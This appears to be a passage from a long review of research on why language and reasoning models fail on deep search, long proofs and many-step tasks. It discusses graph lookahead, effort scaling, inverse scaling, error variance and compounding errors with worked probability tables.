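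The results for simple chains suggest that much of the models' difficulty was in finding each next link in a jumbled list. A chain requires no search, since each node leads to only one other. The models did much better on chains than on branching graphs, but they still failed when the chains were long enough (the longest had a depth of 1,536). When the team listed the links in the order of travel, every model was nearly perfect, which shows that the models could write out a very long path.

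R1's chain of thought shows the same weakness. The team read 20 attempts in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a link that was in the list, and in 5 it had missed one of the branches at the start. In one case it considered the correct link, (860, 227), and then wrote that it "is not listed". After a mistake like this, R1 usually followed the wrong branch without further errors and reported that it led nowhere. In another 20 attempts, R1 gave a wrong path, and 16 of these paths contained a link it had invented.

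Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models are limited by their reasoning ability, but the transcripts suggest a narrower problem. R1 seems to have understood the task and used a sensible method, but it sometimes misread the list and gave up without checking again. This is different from being unable to plan, though it is a serious fault in a system that has to work through hundreds of facts.

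The team also turned the same kind of graph into a logic problem in English. Each link became a sentence such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", but with invented adjectives. The model only had to name the next step of the proof, a single word, yet the reasoning models began to fail at much smaller lookaheads, between 10 and 64. Their accuracy then settled near chance, at about a half with two branches and a quarter with four. At large lookaheads GPT-4o appeared to be the best model, probably because it answered in fewer than ten tokens and so guessed more often.

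The English sentences follow only eight patterns, so a short program could turn them back into number pairs, although the team expected the English version to be hard to solve with a program. The comparison is most useful for showing that the reasoning models' limit can't be a fixed number of reasoning steps. The limit fell from about 100 or more with number pairs to around 16 to 32 in English, even though the underlying structure stayed the same.

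### How hard real problems are

To see whether real problems require a lookahead as large as 200, where models had failed, Rameshkumar and colleagues measured the lookahead between pairs of nodes in large real networks, including encyclopedic facts, scientific citations, biomedical interactions and program code. In both a network of Wikidata facts and a pool of 24 other networks, 99% of pairs had a lookahead of 100 or less. They conclude that most real cases are within the range where reasoning models succeed, with a long tail of cases beyond it. One example from the tail is a question about how many asteroids were found between one of Jupiter's large Trojan asteroids and the asteroid 4239 Goodman, which takes 177 steps through another set of Wikidata facts.

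Their figures for proofs are much less reassuring. The models' proof planning collapsed at lookaheads of 16 to 32 steps. In NaturalProofs, a collection of real mathematical proofs, the median length is 16 lines and the 75th percentile is 32. If each line of proof counts as one step of lookahead, as the team assumes, between a quarter and a half of these proofs are too long for the models.

That assumption is doubtful. Someone writing a proof rarely has to choose between several equally long and equally plausible branches, and knowledge of the subject helps them tell which step looks promising. The invented adjectives remove that help. The team also ran a more direct test on the real proofs. They altered one detail in each proof, such as a quantifier or the direction of an inequality, and asked the models to find the faulty line. Accuracy again fell sharply as the proofs got longer. But the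 models also reported errors in unaltered proofs, partly because the collection is messy, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the length.

### Apple's puzzles with newer models

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, went back to puzzles. They used three of Apple's four, all but Blocks World, and six others: Sudoku, the Rubik's Cube, graph colouring, a water-jug puzzle, sums in which letters stand for digits, and Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions). They tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, and the newer GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. A program checked every solution in full. It is a little too lenient on Checker Jumping, because it lets a piece jump over another of its own colour, but this could only raise the scores.

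Utsho and colleagues report the same abrupt failures as the Apple team. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size, which varied by puzzle. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

They interpret the abruptness as evidence about how the models work. If a model really follows an algorithm, they argue, its accuracy should decline gradually, and a sudden collapse suggests that it relies on shallow patterns. Their own arithmetic undermines this argument. They point out that a solver that gets each move right with probability p will complete a solution of L moves with probability of about p^L. Suppose a solver follows the Tower of Hanoi procedure faithfully but slips on 1% of moves:

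| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |

The solver's accuracy collapses within three disks, even though its method and error rate stay the same. A slightly unreliable solver should therefore be expected to fail abruptly on this puzzle, and such a failure does not show that it lacks an algorithm.

Utsho and colleagues' definition of a collapse has a related weakness. They place the threshold at the size where accuracy falls most steeply, but every declining curve has a steepest point, even one that declines gently. The evidence for a collapse therefore has to come from how far accuracy drops.

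They also found that better performance on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to the others. This finding is more relevant to general intelligence because all nine puzzles require a solver to follow fixed rules throughout, so a model with a general skill at this should improve on all of them together.

### Proofs that fit on a few pages

Konstantine Arkoudas and Serafim Batzoglou deliberately avoided puzzles of this kind in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). They make much the same objection as Lawsen, that the Tower of Hanoi tests bookkeeping more than reasoning. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, uses problems that take up only a few pages. The model has to write, check or repair proofs in a logical notation simple enough to fit in a short prompt, and a program checks the result line by line. The symbols have no meaning outside the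 problem, so general knowledge is of little use.

Success on competition problems was a poor guide to whether a model could write a sound proof with unfamiliar symbols. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar scores on MATH-500 (87.6%, 91.5% and 91%), but scored 35%, 49% and 94% on one of ProofGrid's simpler proof-writing tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, scored only 6% on a harder proof-writing task, where o3 scored 22%.

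Arkoudas and Batzoglou evaluated 24 models, from late 2024 onwards, and describe the progress as "strikingly rapid". The best models now do well on several basic tasks. Some of the hardest tasks are still beyond every model, especially those whose proofs involve tracking many combinations at once. Running out of space can't explain these failures, because the problems and answers are short.

Their checking program, which ignores small slips of notation and finds the first real error in a proof, showed that leading models often plan a proof well but make mistakes in carrying it out. The models also wrote steps that they rejected as invalid when shown the same steps in isolation. In these cases a model could apply the rule of logic but did not do so consistently within a longer argument. R1's mistakes in DeepRD were similar, as was the failure on the Tower of Hanoi by models that knew the procedure.

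### A search through citations

*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested models from the summer of 2026 on a task much closer to DeepRD. Abulhair Saparov also co-authored the DeepRD study. The test uses real scientific papers published from April 2026 onwards, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each model receives a text of up to about 200,000 tokens that mixes the papers' titles and reference lists with unrelated material such as essays or computer code. It then has to determine whether one paper can be reached from another by following citations in either direction.

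The depth of a question is the number of papers on the path, counting both ends. Each paper belongs to a connected group of 100 to 250 papers, and long side paths lead away from the correct route. To answer "no" properly, a model has to explore the whole group around the starting paper. The settings that Tran and Saparov list include no tools, and for the main results they set reasoning effort to "low". The models answered this share of the yes/no questions correctly:

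| Model | Depth 4 | Depth 8 | Depth 16 | Depth 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 96% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 89% | 68% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 82% | 68% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 100% | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 94% | 71% | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 88% | 57% | 50% | 56% |

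At depths 16 and 32, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen models scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, but they answered "no" to almost every question. At depth 32, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly rejected all 22 unconnected pairs but recognised only 1 of the 21 connected ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the opposite bias, accepting all 21 connected pairs and rejecting only 8 of the 22 unconnected ones. Each score in the table comes from 28 to 43 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

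The same models did better when they had to choose which of four papers was reachable. At depth 32, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 69% of the time and Luna 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. The models may be able to find long paths when they know that one exists, or they may have picked the paper whose subject was closest to the starting paper's, a shortcut that Tran and Saparov acknowledge.

Tran and Saparov added a fifth option, that none of the papers was reachable, which was never correct. Across all depths, Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14%, because it chose the new option 85 times out of 100. It also wrote about half as much, averaging 306 tokens instead of 639. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%. The smallest Qwen model behaved like Luna, and for at least these two models, much of the failure seems to come from stopping the search too soon.

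The hardest task was counting every paper that can be reached, which allows no such shortcut. Luna and the Qwen models never gave a correct count. In a separate run of 100 counting questions, Luna's typical answer was 30% of the true number. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right for 79% of the groups of 100 papers but only 25% of the groups of 250. The depth of the question made no consistent difference on this task, which makes sense because a solver has to visit every paper in the group whatever its shape.

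The amount of irrelevant text mattered less than the search. When Tran and Saparov lengthened the text from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Luna's overall accuracy stayed around 40%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Tran and Saparov also tested three models at higher effort settings, which might be fairer for a hard search, and found no reliable benefit. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at low effort, 75% at medium and 66% at high, and the smallest Qwen model stayed at about 40%. But Luna rose from 38% to 48% at high effort. It gained ten correct answers and lost none, which is unlikely to be chance, although it used eight times as many output tokens. They did not try higher effort on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's stronger model in the test, so its near-chance scores apply only to the low setting.

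### A threshold that moves

These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold. R1 and o3-mini could handle a lookahead of about 100 in a bare list of numbers, while much newer models failed within 16 papers in GraphNIAH. The newer models are not worse at reasoning, but GraphNIAH hides the citation links in a long text and was run at low effort. The number of steps a model can handle in one test is therefore a poor guide to the number in another, and only comparisons within a single test can show whether the threshold moves.

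The clearest comparison is between versions 3.6 and 3.8 of Google's Flash model, which came out six weeks apart. Multiple-choice accuracy at depth 16 rose from 62% to 100%. Counting accuracy rose from 52% to 79% for groups of 100 papers, and from zero to 25% for groups of 250. The threshold moved this far on problems that neither version is likely to have seen.

Model size made much less difference. The largest Qwen model has about eleven times as many parameters as the smallest and uses nearly six times as many for each token. It did somewhat better at depth 8, but both were close to chance on the yes/no questions from depth 16, and neither could count. In DeepRD, by contrast, R1 could handle harder problems than V3, the ordinary model that DeepSeek had trained further to make R1. The comparison is imperfect because some of V3's failures came from running out of tokens. Still, the evidence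 suggests that training matters more than parameter count for this kind of search.

Accuracy also fell more abruptly for some models than for others. On the yes/no questions, Luna dropped from 94% to chance as the depth increased from 4 to 8, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined more gradually and was still at 67% at depth 32. The test used only four depths, each twice the last, so we can't tell exactly how steeply accuracy fell between them.

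All the models still got worse as the search became deeper or the groups larger, so the tests give no reason to think the threshold has disappeared. They also can't show how far further training would move it. Tran and Saparov did not test any Claude model, OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. Tran and Saparov can generate new questions automatically as new papers appear, so it should be possible to test later models the same way without reusing questions that may have entered the training data.

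## Why models sometimes think less, or worse, on harder problems

Reasoning models sometimes write less as a problem grows, as Apple's team saw in its puzzles. They can also write at great length without getting closer to the answer, and on some questions their accuracy falls when they think for longer. Each of these three findings needs its own measurement, though people often treat them as one. Researchers can detect a drop in effort by counting tokens as problems grow, but they have to examine the chain of thought to learn whether the tokens helped. They have to vary the amount of thinking on the same question to show that longer thinking lowers accuracy.

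### Fewer tokens on larger problems

Three months before the Apple study, *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) reported a similar fall on a logic puzzle called Tents. The player gets a grid with trees in some squares and must give each tree its own tent, directly beside it. No two tents may touch, even diagonally, and the number of tents in each row and column must match the numbers at the edge. The researchers measured problem size by the number of squares, and a known algorithm solves the puzzle in time proportional to that number. The models received the grid as text and had to return it filled in, without running code.

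On the puzzles they solved, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini used tokens roughly in proportion to the size of the grid. No model solved a puzzle with more than 100 squares. The token count for o3-mini peaked around that size and fell on larger grids. Estermann and Wattenhofer suggest a "frustration" effect, but they did not see the fall in any other model.

The steady growth was measured only in successful attempts, whereas the later fall comes from failed ones, because every attempt beyond 100 squares failed. A failed attempt can be short because the model made a wrong deduction early, reached a wrong answer and stopped. Early mistakes could therefore explain part of the fall.

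Raising o3-mini's effort setting from low to medium or high made its token use rise faster with grid size. The high setting let it solve larger grids, up to 10 × 10, but it also used more tokens on small grids that it could already solve with less effort.

Some models from 2026 still use fewer tokens on harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compares failed attempts only with other failed attempts, so a difference in length between successes and failures can't explain the result. From the easiest of its four levels to the hardest, the average length of a failed attempt fell from 101,700 tokens to 73,900 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 79,100 to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models also changed strategy more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, which the paper interprets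 as giving up on each line of reasoning sooner. But over all problems, Kimi K2.6 used slightly more tokens at the hardest level than at the easiest.

Models can sometimes solve harder problems without using more tokens. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to find the largest number in longer and longer lists. Its token use levelled off while its accuracy stayed nearly perfect, because the network can compare many numbers at once without writing out each comparison.

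Counts of thinking tokens can be unreliable. Estermann and Wattenhofer couldn't get a count for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so they used its response time instead. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), Kimi K3 was the only model tested that showed its full reasoning. When a company shows only a summary of the reasoning, outsiders may still get a token count for billing, but they can't check what the tokens were used for.

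### Long reasoning that leads nowhere

On problems of mixed difficulty, wrong answers usually take longer than right ones. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 translated material from a logic textbook into a formal language. Its median failed attempt used four to six times as many thinking tokens as its median success. This is compatible with the falling token counts in mathematics, since a model may think for a long time on a problem slightly beyond its ability and stop sooner on one far beyond it.

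Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, examined long, incorrect responses from two open models, R1 and QwQ. On the 2024 AIME, the models used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones and switched between ideas 418% more often. The team calls it "underthinking" when a model drops a promising idea too early.

The score for a wrong response is 1 − T̂/T, where T is its total number of tokens and T̂ is the number up to the end of the first correct idea. In one example, QwQ's first idea took 411 tokens and would have led to the answer. The model then moved through 24 other ideas and finished with a guess after 7,681 tokens in total, for a score of 0.946. A response with no correct idea scores zero, because its problem is a lack of understanding rather than persistence.

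Wang and colleagues judged whether each idea was correct by giving two smaller models the right answer and asking whether the idea could lead to it. By this method, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct idea. That figure is probably too high, because in a check on 90 responses, the method counted about 18% of the wrong ideas as correct. If such mistakes were independent, a response with ten wrong ideas would have an 87% chance of getting credit for at least one.

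The team's attempt to fix the problem is better evidence. For the first 600 tokens of each idea, they lowered the model's score for words such as "alternatively", which cut the odds of such a word by a factor of about 20. QwQ's accuracy on the AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%, so some of its switching did cause failures. R1 used fewer than half as many switching words as before, but its accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, so its frequent switching seems to be mostly a symptom of being stuck. When a prompt told R1 to finish every idea, its accuracy slipped to 72.4%. Taking the shortest of four R1 answers was much simpler and worked better, giving 81.4% without changing how the model reasoned.

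Long, wrong responses also occur outside mathematics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The hardest of its three tests, HiToM, uses stories with deceptive characters and asks questions nested up to four levels deep, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla believes an object is. Reasoning models did not consistently beat ordinary ones. R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated in its longest responses, which ran to about 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

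Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is about 8,000 characters of English. If the limit applied to R1, many of its long errors could be unfinished answers. The limit might also explain part of another result. When the team stopped a small Qwen model after 1,500 thinking tokens and made it answer, its accuracy on HiToM rose from 48% to 71%. But the same model scored only 56% with its reasoning switched off, so a moderate amount of thinking did help.

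The multiple-choice format was another cause of wasted effort. R1 often searched for reasons to justify the listed options instead of following the story. When the team removed the options, R1's accuracy rose from 55% to 69%.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Gong and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort setting of OpenAI's o3. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 84% at the lowest setting to 69% at the highest, but the setting made little difference on the two easier tests. Because the researchers chose how much effort to request, this result is stronger evidence about whether more reasoning causes errors than the length of R1's wrong answers.

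In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked each model to think more or less. In the natural version, they let the model decide how much to think, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The natural version can't show whether longer thinking causes worse answers, because a model that is already confused tends to write more.

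One group of tasks hid a trivial question among irrelevant details. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add some sentences about probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it thought for longer. While reasoning, models would consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant numbers. With five distracting sentences, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but only in the natural version, where the prompt did not set how long to think. This suggests that R1's long answers were probably a sign that it was already confused, rather than the cause of the confusion.

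In a second task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress as it thought longer, although hours of study were the best predictor. A few worked examples largely corrected this. The remaining task used logic puzzles with many interlocking clues. Longer answers were less accurate in the natural version, but in the controlled version Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as its thinking budget increased.

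Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose failures, and the same models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests when they thought for longer. The results show that more thinking can do harm, but not that it usually does.

*CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, gives a better idea of how often this happens. Raising the effort setting from low to high improved five of ten models, made no significant difference to four, and harmed one. The model it harmed, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got caught in repetitive reasoning and used up its 20 permitted steps. The models that spent the most reasoning tokens per round also tended to have the lowest scores, but this doesn't show that thinking is harmful, since most models did as well or better with more of it.

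Effort settings are also an imperfect way to control thinking. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the setting barely affected the length of two models' reasoning on arithmetic. It suggests that the setting works more like an upper limit, and that training largely determines how many tokens a model uses on each problem. When a test finds no benefit from higher effort, the model may therefore not have done much more thinking. The same doubt applies to GraphNIAH's results at different effort settings, except where the token count clearly rose, as it did for GPT-5.6 Luna.

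### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A model that fails after long reasoning might give the same wrong answer every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured the difference by asking each question at least 30 times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

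Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The team calls variance divided by total error "error-incoherence".

In their coding test, a program scores 1 if it passes a given check and 0 if it fails. If a model's programs pass in a fraction p of attempts, the bias term is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to the failure rate, 1 − p, so the variance share is p. For a check that the model passes 20% of the time, the error is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 and the variance share is 20%. If the model improves and passes 80% of the time, the error falls to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 but the share rises to 80%, so the better model can have the higher share.

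Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took more reasoning. These questions were also harder, so the team split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer half, meaning its mistakes were more scattered.

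*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead that the scatter may come from the questions, which would make it weak evidence about the models. For many questions, only one or two options may have a short plausible argument in their favour, while several may have a longer one. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers did not choose which attempts would be long.

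The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function step by step. The larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, as if they learned the goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

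Readers objected that "incoherence" sounds like muddled reasoning in general. In the LessWrong discussion under *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, members of the team agreed that the word had caused confusion and that some of their claims about future AI were too strong. They revised the text to clarify that they had measured only how consistent the mistakes were.

A high variance share is fairly good news for scaling. When the team averaged o4-mini's answers over up to 32 attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. More test-time compute can therefore remove much of the error due to variance on a multiple-choice test. Averaging is harder when a model acts in the world, because it often can't undo its actions and start again.

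### Explanations for reduced effort

Penalising length in training is the simplest way to produce a model that thinks less on the hardest problems. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts a small amount. Thinking for longer raises the expected reward only while each extra token adds more to the chance of success than it subtracts from the reward. The model soon reaches that limit on an easy problem and takes longer to reach it on a harder one. On a hopeless problem the chance of success stays near zero, so the best policy is to stop at once. The token count would therefore rise with difficulty and then fall, as both Apple's team and Estermann and Wattenhofer found. If this is the reason, the drop in effort results from the model's failure on large problems and does not explain that failure.

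Training a model to think briefly can make it worse at hard problems. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a model that uses about a third fewer thinking tokens than a comparable Qwen model, 8,229 instead of 12,643. Of that reduction, 86% came from cutting the thinking that the Qwen model did after its answer was settled. But when both models could think for up to 80,000 tokens, the concise one solved 25 fewer problems on a hard set, where the Qwen model often found the answer only after a very long search.

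Even without a penalty on length, a model could also learn a habit of stopping early if nearly all the successful solutions in its training were short. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) suggests that rewarding length isn't enough to fix this. In its experiments on Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the models did write more, but the later increases tended to come with more repetition. With a reward for short answers, the 4-billion-parameter model's responses became shorter at first and then longer again, mainly because its wrong answers grew longer.

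Models may also be **sensibly refusing** to write out thousands of tedious steps, as Chan saw on the Tower of Hanoi. But in the Spanish replication, Gemini 2.5 Pro's effort fell even when each answer was short. The 2026 mathematics problems also fit this explanation poorly, because the models wrote tens of thousands of tokens before they failed.

The explanation that matters most for general intelligence is that models can't make use of more thought. *TopoBench* (2026), a test of spatial puzzles, offers some evidence for this. DeepSeek V3.2 openly gave up in 464 of 900 attempts, always after writing at least 22,000 tokens. It wrote an average of 42,000 tokens before giving up, twice the length of its correct answers. It seems more likely that the model ran out of useful ideas or space than that it quit by habit. But it wrote more and gave up more often on harder puzzles, so comparing lengths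 can't fully separate the two explanations.

A better experiment would give a model problems just beyond the difficulty where its effort starts to fall, and prevent it from ending its chain of thought. Researchers can already do this with open models, for example by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tries to stop. If accuracy recovers, the model had stopped too early. If the model only repeats itself, the next step would be to train it on longer correct solutions and see whether its effort peaks at a different difficulty. The methods that Wang and Gong tried mostly cut off or redirect reasoning that has become unproductive, rather than extend it. Their results show that some failures come from using reasoning poorly, but not whether a model that stops early would succeed if it continued.

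## How small errors add up over long tasks

A model that keeps working at full effort can still fail a long task because of an occasional error, and on some puzzles this failure looks like a sudden loss of ability.

### A constant error rate

Suppose a solver gets each step right with probability p, regardless of earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps without an error is p^n. The table extends the earlier example of a solver that gets 1% of its Tower of Hanoi moves wrong, and adds two solvers that make fewer errors.

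| Disks | Moves | 1% errors (p = 0.99) | 0.1% errors (p = 0.999) | 0.01% errors (p = 0.9999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

The chance of success falls so steeply because each extra disk roughly squares it. The number of moves in Checker Jumping grows more slowly, so the 99% solver's chance of success would fall only from 45% with eight checkers of each colour to 30% with ten.

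To find the number of steps that a solver completes half the time, set p^n equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If a solver gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error when p = 0.99, 693 steps when p = 0.999 and 6,931 steps when p = 0.9999. When p is close to 1, the number of steps is almost inversely proportional to the error rate, so a solver that makes a tenth as many errors can go about ten times as far. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be only 0.9 percentage points. The number of steps also depends on how reliable the solver has to be. The 99% solver can complete only about 22 steps with 80% success and 5 steps with 95%.

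### LeCun's argument that LLMs must drift

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula in 2023 to argue that LLMs are a dead end. LLMs are autoregressive, meaning each token they write becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun supposed that each new token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers for good. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. Training can reduce e but not eliminate it. LeCun was still saying that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

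*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out that the formula assumes that every token has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that a model can't recover from an error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025).

The formula can give absurd results when applied to single tokens. Lawsen calculates that a model with 99.9% accuracy per token would have less than a 0.005% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. Yet DeepSeek V3.2's correct answers to the spatial puzzles in TopoBench averaged about 21,000 tokens. At that accuracy, the chance of writing 21,000 tokens without an error would be less than one in a billion.

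Either fatal errors are far rarer than one token in a thousand, or models recover from many of their errors, and probably both are true. A model can word the same step in many ways, so most tokens are not decisive. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) therefore keeps an error rate per token but sorts the tokens by how they depend on distant parts of the text. Models also correct themselves, as Claude did on Apple's medium-sized puzzles, where it tried wrong solutions before finding the right one. *MASIF* (2026) examined local errors in systems of several cooperating agents. In 20.3% of cases, the agent that made the error repaired it in the same turn or the next, and in another 14.3% it worked around it.

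LeCun's formula is more useful for tasks where every step must be correct and mistakes can't be undone, such as the lists of moves that Apple scored strictly. For these tasks, researchers need to know how large the error rate is and whether it stays constant.

### Carrying out a plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a plan and all the knowledge needed to follow it, so that they tested only whether the models could carry it out. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 40 and the new word is worth −12, the correct reply is 28.

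The team first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. That implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn, so its accuracy must have dropped after the first turn. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge and their first-turn accuracy was nearly the same.

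The models might have done worse in later turns because the conversation was longer, or because it contained their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the history. When they replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy at turn 100 further, and more wrong answers lowered it more. The team calls this self-conditioning, and attributes it to LLMs learning to produce a likely continuation of a text, which for a transcript full of mistakes is another mistake. Models with over 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with length when the history was correct, but wrong answers still made them less accurate.

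*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for how errors cause further errors. If q is the error rate when all earlier steps are correct and c measures the influence of earlier errors, the error rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 1% and c = 0.01, the error rate reaches 2.7% at step 100 and 7.2% at step 200. The paper presents the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data.

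Self-conditioning can't explain why models fail a puzzle where a single mistake counts as failure, because the model has no earlier mistakes to imitate until it has already failed. A possible exception is that wrong drafts in the chain of thought could lead to the first mistake. The effect matters more in long tasks that can still succeed after a few errors, because one mistake may lead to many others.

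With thinking switched on, earlier errors no longer made Qwen3 models less accurate. At turn 100, they were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them toward the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. Earlier answers may also have influenced them less, since their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers. For models without thinking, deleting old turns from the conversation also helped, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

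Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, large ordinary models such as DeepSeek-V3 could add up no more than six. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed over 100. The last column of this table gives the constant error rate that would produce each result.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
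|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These results also count against LeCun's argument, because the models that wrote more tokens could complete far more steps. But addition is an easy test, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, which it can't do when each step depends on the one before. Sinha and colleagues say success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

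The difficulty of each step matters as well as the number of steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) gave Qwen3 models of the same sizes a written counter to raise by one each turn, and the counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through MD5, a standard procedure that turns a file into a short code, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. The paper presents this as evidence against the pessimistic reading of p^n, although the run relied on repeated attempts at the arithmetic to make it reliable.

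### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) accepted that models make errors and built a system, MAKER, to catch them. They tested it on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Even a solver that made one error in 10,000 moves would have less than a 1 in 10^45 chance of a perfect solution. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is not trained to reason at length.

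MAKER sends the model a separate request for each move. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position and a simple procedure that moves the smallest disk every other turn, but leaves out the rest of the history. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the program copies into the next prompt.

The program repeats each request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model is right with probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. The correct answer's lead then goes up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches either k or −k. The chance that the correct answer wins is

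1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99, the fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely:

| Required lead (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

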